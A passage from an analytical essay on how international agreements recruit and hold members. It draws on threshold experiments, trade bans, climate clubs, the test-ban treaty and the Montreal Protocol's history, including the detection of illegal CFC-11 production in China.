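In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this problem by having 40 groups of ten students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game for real money. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum. Before contributing, the players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

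In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. Each player's share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who gave nothing while the others gave their share would save €6 but lose €15. In the second version, players knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In the third, they knew the loss, but a computerised wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips after they had contributed. In the fourth, both were uncertain.

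When the players knew the threshold, 18 of the 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, including all ten that didn't know how large the loss would be. In each of the two groups that failed, one player had given much less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe. Sixteen had contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at best a one in five chance. These 20 groups contributed about 77 to 80 chips on average, roughly half as many as the groups that knew the threshold. At least three quarters of their players gave less than they had pledged, while nearly all the players who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged.

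Players had an incentive not to buy expensive chips, because each cost €1 and was worth only €0.20 to the player who bought it. With the threshold anywhere in a range of 100 chips, an extra chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also got €0.05 back from the pool. Each chip reduces the risk more when the range is narrower. Barrett and Dannenberg calculate that, with these stakes, players should be able to cooperate only if the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips.

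Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that figure with 500 students, using ranges of different widths centred on 150 chips. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of the ten groups were certain to avoid the catastrophe and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided the catastrophe. The share of players who kept their pledges fell from 98 percent when the threshold was known to 55 percent when the range was 20 chips wide and 18 percent when it was 100 chips wide.

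These experiments are an imperfect guide to governments, because the players were students who played once for a few euros, and the ten in each group were identical, which made a fair share easy to find. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none at all. But the range of uncertainty that allowed cooperation was only about a tenth of the threshold, and governments know far less precisely how capable an AI system must be before it becomes dangerous. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that fear of a catastrophe would not be enough to hold a climate agreement together, and that negotiators should also look to measures such as trade restrictions against non-members.

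## What can bring reluctant countries in?

In the ten-country example, where no more than three countries join a stable agreement, outsiders benefit from the others' restraint and lose nothing by staying out. Governments can change that by cutting trade with outsiders or by paying them to join. They can also write a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

### Trade bans and the tipping point

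Suppose the members of the ten-country agreement stop trading with non-members, and each broken trading relationship costs both countries 5 units. If six countries are already in, a seventh that stays out loses 30 units. If it joins, it loses 15, because it stops trading only with the three that remain outside.

| Others already in | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, trade ban | Stay out, trade ban |
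|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | −35.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 15.5 | −16 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 22 | 29.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 27.5 | 39.5 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 50 | 81.5 | 50 | 36.5 |

With the trade ban, a country does better by joining once six others have joined, so six is the tipping point. If all ten join, each gets 50 and none loses any trade. But an agreement with no members is also stable, because the first country to join would lose its trade with all nine others.

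Barrett modelled this kind of tipping point in 1997, with the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members in mind. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, explain that a treaty can remove the risk of going first by taking effect only when membership passes the tipping point. In the ten-country example the threshold would be seven. If only five countries sign, the treaty binds none of them and they lose nothing. Once seven have signed, the other three do better by joining.

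An experiment tested the idea on 400 students in groups of five. In each round, a player could contribute to a common pool, which helped everyone, or keep 3 extra tokens. A group could also vote to link the pool to trade, so that contributors and non-contributors stopped trading with each other. In half the groups, one vote was enough to create the link. The other half needed three or four votes, depending on the tipping point, and the players who voted for the link then had to contribute.

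When trade was worth little, all 20 groups under the single-vote rule tried linking, but fewer than half cooperated. Under the binding rule, only three quarters of the groups tried it, but those groups succeeded. The difference was smaller when trade was worth more. Of the 19 groups that tried linking under each rule, 15 did very well under the single-vote rule and almost all did under the binding rule.

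A trade ban works only if outsiders believe that members will impose it. If nine countries are in and one refuses, cutting off trade costs the holdout 45 and each member 5. If the holdout won't give in, the members would be better off trading with it, and the holdout knows this. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) points out that a punishment usually becomes less credible as it becomes more severe. The ozone treaty's threat was believable because trade with outsiders would have let production of the banned chemicals move abroad, so members had their own reason to stop that trade.

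Threats are also more credible when carrying them out would not hurt the country making them or its allies. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, to begin less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due.

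### Clubs

A club gives its members benefits that outsiders don't get. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Unlike a trade ban, a small tariff can benefit the countries that impose it, because foreign sellers bear part of the cost.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) considers whether the United States would join a club of all the other high-income countries with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $1.2 billion a year inside the club and gain $7 billion outside it. With a 4 percent tariff, it would gain $35.5 billion inside and lose $8.6 billion outside. The gain comes from the tariff on countries outside the club, so it would disappear if everyone joined. The United States would then stay in to avoid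 being the only country facing the tariff.

Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and looked for stable clubs at four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if all join | Regions in, lower tariff | Regions in, higher tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 18% | 9 (1% tariff) | all 15 (2% or more) |
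| $50 | 36% | about 3 (2% tariff) | 13 (6% tariff) |
| $100 | 72% | about 4 (9% tariff) | fewer than 15 (10% tariff) |

The rows with about three or four members are averages, because in those cases the model kept switching between different small groups. The cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price, while the penalty for staying out doesn't depend on it. A ban on a valuable technology requires its members to give up a lot, so it probably resembles the $100 club more than the $25 one. The regions that would have to give up the most were the least likely to join. Canada joined in 88 percent of the cases with a tariff, China in 63 percent, India in 53 percent and South Africa in 45 percent.

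These results depend on nobody retaliating. Nordhaus assumes that countries would first amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, since countries keep their tariffs low only because they expect others to do the same. If outsiders can retaliate, no country gains by joining until more than half of the others have joined, and for some values of trade no country ever gains. An agreement with no members is therefore always stable when retaliation is possible.

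A tariff on all of a country's goods, whatever their carbon content, faces the legal objection that it conflicts with existing trade treaties. Nordhaus accepts this and would rather change the law openly than strain the meaning of its exceptions, but he warns that the danger to the trading system may outweigh the benefits. Barrett also asks who has the right to decide what a country owes, and thinks that blunt sanctions in support of an unfair treaty could start a trade war. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, found that when two groups of countries differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer, the threat of an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive.

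The European Union's carbon border charge, which began in full on 1 January 2026, is the nearest real case. It applies to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, and its size depends on the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus had expected charges like this to recruit few countries, because they miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so a charge on imported electricity would barely affect its coal power stations.

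Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad from the EU's carbon border charge, which gives other governments a reason to collect the money themselves. Turkey, a large exporter of steel and cement to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for an emissions trading scheme. Other countries have resisted. Russia filed a WTO complaint against the charge in May 2025, and in a joint statement that August the EU promised the United States more flexibility in applying it. Importers can't buy the certificates for their 2026 goods until February 2027, so governments have so far been reacting to an expected cost.

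### Payments

If a country would lose 5 by joining and its membership is worth 8 to the others, the others can pay it 6 and everyone gains. This works less well when all the countries are equally tempted to leave. In the ten-country example, four members get 14 each, or 56 in total. Any one of them could get 15.5 by leaving, so keeping all four would take 62, which is more than they have.

Payments can bring in reluctant countries if some countries commit to staying whatever happens, as Carraro and Siniscalco showed in 1993. Suppose the three original members make that commitment. They can recruit two more countries by paying them 4 each, or 8 in total, and the larger agreement is worth 18 more to the three of them. If they recruit four countries, the payments use up the whole gain.

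Nordhaus leaves payments out of the climate club because arguments over how to divide the gains can destabilise it. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally and any two of them can form an agreement. Two of them can do better by proposing 110 each and leaving 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them more than 110, and any other division can be overturned in the same way.

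A badly designed payment can also encourage the activity it is meant to stop. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could pay for emission cuts in poorer ones and count them towards their own targets. Many of these payments went to factories that destroyed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. According to work that Barrett cites, a factory could earn almost twice as much from destroying the gas as from selling the refrigerant, which gave it a reason to make more of both. Ending these emissions directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion. The ozone treaty instead pays developing countries' compliance costs.

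Governments can also persuade a reluctant country to join by asking less of it. The Kyoto Protocol gave Russia an emissions limit so generous that the country's 2005 emissions were nearly 29 percent below it, and Russia could sell the surplus. Such a concession brings a country in but does little to restrain it.

Historical evidence suggests that assistance works better than threats at getting countries to join agreements. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* compared more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950 and found that monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect on how many countries ratified. It found more support for the view that assistance encourages countries to join. But ratification counts are weak evidence about how to recruit the few states that matter most to a technology ban.

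### Making every country decisive

A ratification threshold can give countries a reason to join without any punishment or payment. If the ten-country treaty takes effect only when all ten ratify it, a single refusal would stop it. Refusing would leave a country with 9.5 instead of 50, so all ten join.

This design is weak if one country refuses anyway. The other nine can abandon the treaty and get 9.5 each, or drop the threshold, go ahead without the tenth and get 41.5 each. They would be tempted to go ahead, which would give the holdout 81.5, so a country that expects this will refuse. The threshold therefore works only if the others would let the treaty fail, and they have the same reason to relent as countries that threaten to abandon an agreement if somebody cheats.

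A lower threshold still helps. In the ten-country example, if the treaty needs seven members, each of the seven gets 27.5 instead of 9.5. The three outsiders get 51.5 each, compared with 15.5 for an outsider to an agreement of three without a threshold. This may explain why governments that never plan to sign a treaty accept a threshold in it. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models countries that first agree on a threshold, then decide whether to sign, and then choose how much to do. Some of them form an agreement that only the threshold holds together, and the rest stay out.

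### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, shows how too high a threshold can keep a treaty from taking effect. It requires ratification by 44 named states, which are those that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. If each state had an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that the treaty never took effect would be 90 percent. Even at 1 percent each, it would be 36 percent.

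The real chances were worse, because the list included every country with a nuclear arsenal. India objected to the clause that made its ratification necessary and blocked agreement at the talks in Geneva. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and remains a signatory, but it withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

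Support has kept growing elsewhere. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the CTBTO, the organisation that prepares for the treaty. Tonga isn't one of the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can take effect, so its ratification brought that no closer.

Yet nuclear testing has almost stopped. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996. India and Pakistan each held a short series of tests in 1998, and North Korea tested from 2006 to 2017 (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). The five older nuclear powers have declared no test explosion since 1996. Each probably holds back partly because a test would free its rivals to test too, and the United States and Russia had already learned a great deal from earlier tests. The treaty may also have helped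 before taking effect, since its organisation runs a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions. But the organisation can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

This restraint has become less secure. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume nuclear testing and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. The UN's disarmament chief warned in August 2026 that a new test could trigger others and an arms race. That month the European Union again urged states that have not ratified the test ban treaty to do so, while funding problems threatened monitoring for tests, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

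### A number, a share or a list

The simplest threshold for a treaty to take effect is a minimum number of ratifications. This suits problems that countries contribute to about equally, but states that could never do the restricted work also count toward the total. The Biological Weapons Convention dealt with this by requiring 22 ratifications, including those of the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union.

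A treaty can be set to take effect once countries with a certain share of the restricted activity have joined. This kind of threshold suits harms that add up across countries, because it measures how much of the problem the treaty covers. It also makes it harder for work to move outside the treaty, since less capacity remains there. But when a large country refuses to join, the threshold can become impossible to reach without certain other countries. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries to ratify, including industrialised ones that produced 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced about 36 percent and declined to ratify in 2001. Russia produced about 17 percent, so the others could not reach the threshold without it. Canada and Japan also used their position to win generous credit for their forests. Russia ratified in 2004, and the treaty took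 effect in February 2005.

A list of required countries is most useful for weakest-link harm, when a few capable states could each do the damage. The threshold should then depend on how many absences the others would tolerate. In the earlier example of ten countries and a dangerous technology, the agreement survived one holdout but collapsed with two, so the right threshold would be nine. Requiring all but one also prevents any single state from blocking the agreement. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, modelled players who can commit to demanding a minimum share of a prize, and found that only a unanimity rule led to wasteful delay. Their result applies only partly to treaties, because a player left out of a prize loses, while a country outside a treaty may benefit from the others' restraint without limiting itself.

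Another option is to let willing states waive the threshold for themselves. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set demanding conditions for taking effect but allowed each state to waive them. Most did, and the treaty was in force among them by 1969, although Cuba did not ratify until 2002. Waivers remove the pressure that an all-or-nothing rule puts on holdouts, because the others can proceed without them. The test-ban treaty has no waiver, so its ratifiers can only hold a conference, usually every two years, on how to speed up its entry into force.

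## How did the ozone treaty get every country to join, and what happened when someone cheated?

After thirty years, the test-ban treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect. The ozone treaty took effect fifteen months after governments adopted it in Montreal on 16 September 1987, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. It now has 198 parties, according to the *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard* from IGSD, an American environmental policy institute.

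The treaty mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning solvents. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the layer over Antarctica every spring.

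The harm is additive, so in the simplest theory of treaties no more than three countries would have joined.

### A modest start and a demanding threshold

At first the treaty required much less than a ban. Parties had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it from those levels by a fifth from 1993 and by half from 1998. The United States, which had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, had pushed for cuts of up to 95 percent, while the European Community, a large exporter, had preferred a cap. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also let producers exceed their limits by up to 15 percent of 1986 production, partly to supply developing countries.

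The treaty's original text (FCDO, 1990) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. This definition covers countries that only import the chemicals, and it lets exporters leave foreign sales out of their totals. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 had a consumption of 80. If 20 of the exported tonnes went to countries outside the treaty, its consumption rose to 100, and it had to cut use at home to make up for those sales.

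Under *Article 16*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, the treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states had ratified it and together they accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it covered. Otherwise it would take effect once they did. The United States used nearly 30 percent of the world's CFCs and the European Community about as much, so the treaty could hardly start without either, but no small country could hold it up.

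The US Senate approved ratification by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988. The European Community and most of its members ratified together on 16 December, two weeks before the deadline. When the treaty took effect, 29 states and the Community had joined, representing roughly 83 percent of world consumption. American and European chemical companies competed for the same customers, so neither side wanted to limit its own producers while the other's kept selling. Because the treaty had a threshold for taking effect, neither side had to go first.

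### Cutting off the outsiders

Article 4 of the treaty banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from those countries in 1990. Later they also stopped exporting to them, and from 1993 they refused their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The treaty also required the parties to consider banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 the parties decided this wasn't practicable, since customs officers couldn't tell which boards to stop.

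The treaty covered 83 percent of consumption from its first day, so it had probably already passed the tipping point described earlier. Countries outside it could buy CFCs only from each other and risked losing their best markets for appliances. South Korea, the usual example, had been expanding its own CFC production, but it also exported electronics, cars and refrigerators to countries in the treaty, and it joined in 1992.

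The trade ban exempted any non-party that showed it was meeting the same limits as the members. Taiwan, which other governments would not allow to sign the treaty, kept its trade this way. The exemption also made the ban easier to defend legally, because it penalized countries for using CFCs freely rather than for failing to ratify. Negotiators had consulted a lawyer from the world trade body of the time, who thought the ban could be justified, and no country ever brought a case against it.

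### Ten extra years for developing countries

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987 and expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators. Article 5 therefore let any developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year delay its cuts by ten years. In the meantime, its consumption could grow to that level.

This was a large concession. China had about 1.1 billion people and India about 800 million, so at 0.3 kilograms per person the two could legally have used about 570,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. The world used about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986. If both countries had used their full allowance, they would have cancelled out the 50 percent cut everyone else was making.

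*Who will win the ozone game* says the grace period made the agreement less stable. A country that spends ten years building CFC factories has more to lose from the cuts than it did at the start. The treaty was still intact when the grace period ended, but by then its members had agreed to pay for the factories to close.

### What India and China bargained for

India and China stayed out at first. Neither had done much to damage the ozone layer, and their governments objected to buying expensive substitutes from the same Western companies that had profited from CFCs. They could also wait, because their home markets were big enough to support a CFC industry without exports, so trade restrictions would have hurt them less than they hurt South Korea.

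The parties met in London in June 1990 to settle this. The United States had opposed a new fund, fearing a precedent for climate change, but changed its position weeks before the meeting. The resulting Multilateral Fund had $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The amended *1987 Montreal Protocol* also gained an article on technology transfer and a clause acknowledging that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on rich countries' money and technology.

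The fund pays the "incremental cost" of giving up a chemical, such as the extra cost of refitting a refrigerator factory to use a substitute. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on its executive committee, and neither group can outvote the other. The fund pays for projects with agreed targets and can withhold money if a country misses them. It therefore paid for factories to give up the chemicals, unlike the Kyoto Protocol's payments for destroying HFC-23, which gave factories a reason to make more of the gas.

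The fund was cheap for the countries that paid for it. The first $240 million, spread over three years and shared among the rich parties, was about 1 percent of the $21 billion that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected the treaty to cost the United States alone. *Who will win the ozone game* argues that developing countries didn't make full use of their strong bargaining position. India and China could have asked for more, because if either had refused to join, that could have undone much of what the rich countries were paying for at home.

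The fund has since spent several billion dollars. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Of this, $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years.

### Tightening the limits without starting again

The 1987 cuts would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising even if every country had complied. Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol* lets parties speed up cuts in any chemical already on the list. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, and since 1990 that majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others voting. The decision binds every party, normally six months after the Secretariat's formal notice, and no national parliament has to ratify it.

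| Meeting | CFC limit for rich countries | CFC limit for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | half of 1986 use from 1998 | same cuts, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | none from 2000 | none from 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | none from 1996 | none from 2010 |

Adding a new chemical to the treaty takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have adopted five. The latest, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes for CFCs that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

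A country that ratified in 1988 was therefore accepting cuts that nobody had yet agreed on. This could have put governments off, but the first limits were mild, and any large group of countries could block a change. Countries that might have refused a complete ban in 1987 were already members when the ban came, and leaving would have exposed them to the trade restrictions.

### Which part mattered most?

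Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) gives the trade ban much of the credit for countries joining, because it took away the advantage of staying out. Barrett sees the fund as a complement to the ban. A threat alone might have left poor countries worse off whether or not they joined, and rich countries might not have carried it out against them.

Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, puts more weight on the treaty's expert panels in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). Engineers from the industries that used CFCs sat on the panels and reported where they could replace the chemicals and how soon. The parties tightened the limits to match, which gave companies a reason to look for further replacements, and the next panel reported that more uses could be phased out. In Parson's account, the treaty lasted because complying kept getting easier.

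Substitutes may also have made the treaty easy from the start. Barrett reproduces EPA estimates from the time, which put the treaty's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion over the following century and a half, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided, against $21 billion in costs. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost, so it had reason to act even without a treaty. The chemical company DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Costs then came in below forecast. In 1988 the EPA had expected halving CFC use to cost about $3.55 a kilogram, and by 1993 it expected a complete phase-out to cost $2.45.

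Methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill pests in soil before planting crops such as strawberries, falls under the same treaty as CFCs, with a similar trade ban and the same fund, but was harder to replace. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau 2010) contrasts its delayed phase-out with the success on CFCs, whose use had fallen by almost 95 percent. Rich countries were due to stop using methyl bromide in 2005. That year the United States won exemptions for about 37 percent of its earlier use, and these shrank but continued for more than a decade. The treaty worked slowly when users were well organised and had no good substitute.

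But substitutes don't fully explain why every country joined. India and China knew in 1989 that replacements were coming and still refused to join until the fund existed. The substitutes also depended partly on the treaty. DuPont researched alternatives in the 1970s but shelved the work around 1980 because nobody would buy a more expensive gas while CFCs were legal. Commercial production began only after governments had promised a market.

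Economists have tried to separate these causes using the dates when countries joined. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, treats the ozone treaty as a game in which each government decides every period whether to ratify. In the model, membership becomes more attractive to everyone over time, as it would if substitutes were getting cheaper. Each new member can also speed up the rest, as expected from the trade ban, or delay them, as expected from free-riding. Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, fitted a similar model to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. They used it to simulate how treaty designs in which each ratification encourages the next would bring forward universal membership.

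Comparisons across treaties support the parts of the Montreal design that reward joining. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) surveys the statistical studies. One study of 55 agreements found that precise targets and entry thresholds went with more ratifications. Two others add to the evidence that assistance, such as a fund, encourages countries to join. Stricter obligations put countries off. These are correlations, and a treaty that rich countries care about is likely to have both a fund and many members. Some of the variation is also unrelated to design. For example, a study of two ozone agreements found that democracies were more likely to ratify.

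Different groups of countries had different reasons to join. The United States would have gained even by acting alone. The trade ban probably mattered most to medium-sized exporters like South Korea. The fund probably mattered most to India and China, which had the least to fear from a trade ban and the most future demand for the chemicals. By the time the smallest states joined, the chemicals were disappearing from world markets and staying out offered them very little.

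### Smugglers in the 1990s

The ten-year grace period created two prices for CFC-12. Rich countries stopped almost all production at the end of 1995, but factories in China, India and Mexico could legally continue for years. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on the gas, and in 1995 the federal tax alone was $5.35 a pound, several times what the gas cost in countries that still made it.

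Smugglers brought roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year into the United States in the mid-1990s. Customs officers in Miami ranked CFCs second only to illegal drugs by value among smuggled goods. Smugglers often labelled new CFCs as recycled, because trade in used gas was still legal and chemical tests can't easily tell the two apart. Others declared that their cargo was bound for a foreign port, then sold it on the way.

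Russia was a second source. It told the other parties in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline, and its factories kept making CFCs. The parties restricted its exports, while the World Bank and a group of donor governments paid to close the plants, which stopped production at the end of 2000. In 1997 the parties also agreed that every country must license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, so that officials could check one country's export records against another's import records.

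The smuggled gas was a small fraction of the million tonnes a year the world had once used, and the trade shrank as old cars were scrapped. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the treaty's parties again discussed better licensing and measures against illegal trade in Kigali in November 2026 but could not agree on a decision.

### CFC-11 comes back

Since 2010 the treaty has banned worldwide production of CFC-11 for nearly all uses. Manufacturers had mainly used it to blow bubbles into insulating foam, and old foam in buildings and refrigerators will keep leaking it for decades. Scientists therefore expected emissions to decline slowly.

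Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, and colleagues (2018) reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed. Chemical reactions driven by sunlight destroy about 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the air each year, so with no emissions the concentration would fall by 2 percent a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by only about 0.9 percent a year, because emissions were replacing the rest of what was destroyed. After 2012 it fell at about half that rate.

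Part of the slowdown came from changes in air movement between the stratosphere and the lower atmosphere. After using models to account for this, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, to about 67,000. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which suggested a source in the north. At a station in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose and fell with other industrial gases that the wind carries from eastern Asia.

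A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced much of the rise to eastern China. They used measurements from two stations near the Chinese coast, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the wind brings polluted air, the concentration at these stations jumps for a few hours or days. The team ran weather models backwards to find where each parcel of air had been, then calculated which pattern of emissions would best explain the jumps. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, because large areas of the world have no station near enough to detect their emissions.

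In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11. The chemical was cheap and made good foam. In 2013, under the same treaty, China had begun to limit the supply of the legal alternative, a weaker ozone-depleting gas called HCFC-141b. Those limits probably led some companies to return to the banned CFC-11. The Multilateral Fund had already paid China about $54 million to move its foam industry off CFC-11.

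Detection took five or six years, partly because the extra gas was hard to distinguish from leaks from old foam. New foam keeps most of its CFC-11 for years, so the treaty's technical panel thought that factories must have made 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year to produce an increase of this size. Most of NOAA's stations are in remote places, because their purpose is to measure the world average. Weather could also have explained an odd year or two, so Montzka's team waited for a longer record. The treaty's reports didn't help, because governments write them and illegal factories go unreported.

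Although the Chinese government doubted that illegal producers could account for so much gas, its inspectors visited more than a thousand companies in 2018, found a small number using the gas and closed several illegal producers. The authorities also opened testing laboratories and put monitors in factories that make carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of an insulation company to ten months in prison for buying about 850 tonnes of CFC-11.

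Global emissions then fell quickly, by about 26 percent between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise (Montzka and colleagues, 2021). Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021), using the same two Asian stations, found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to roughly their earlier level, about 5,000 tonnes a year. China's emissions of a related gas, CFC-12, have declined too. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) take their measurements as evidence that the phase-out succeeded.

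### Why years of cheating did so little damage

The extra 13,000 tonnes a year for about six years added roughly 80,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the air. The air already held more than 5 million tonnes, of which about 2 percent, or some 110,000 tonnes, disappears each year, so the cheating offset about nine months of natural removal. Much more CFC-11 is still inside the foam. If the illegal factories made 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year for six years and all of it eventually escaped, it would offset two to four years of removal. CFC-11 supplies only about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere.

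World emissions of CFC-11 peaked in the late 1980s at about 350,000 tonnes a year and had fallen by nearly 300,000 tonnes a year by 2012. The unexpected rise in emissions reversed about 4 percent of that fall.

Each tonne of CFC-11 added only a little to the damage, so the other parties could take six years to notice the cheating and another year to find its source and still lose very little. They had no reason to resume production themselves, because their own restraint protected the ozone layer as much as before. If a single secret factory could have destroyed the whole layer, that delay would have been disastrous. Substitutes helped too, because they left governments with no strategic reason to want CFC-11. The culprits were companies breaking Chinese law, so Beijing lost little by closing them. A state that had ordered the production itself would have been much harder to stop, and the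 treaty's usual response to a breach, advice and money, might not have worked.

A legal exemption may do more damage than the cheating. The treaty doesn't limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that far more was escaping. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, the study projects losses of 3.6 percent of production up to 2100 if nothing changes. This could delay the recovery of the ozone layer outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years.

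Some HFC-23 emissions remain unexplained, because the amount in the atmosphere doesn't match what governments report. The parties considered the gap in Kigali in November 2026 and, according to the Ozone Secretariat, asked their scientists for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. HFC-23 doesn't damage the ozone layer, but governments would rely on the same sort of measurements to catch another violation like the one involving CFC-11.

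The ozone layer is recovering slowly. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), from the UN's weather agency, WMO, gives the projections of the 2022 scientific assessment. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is due out in full at the end of the year. The size of the ozone hole varies a great deal from year to year with the weather. The 2025 hole was small and the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, but ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that long-term recovery was still on track.

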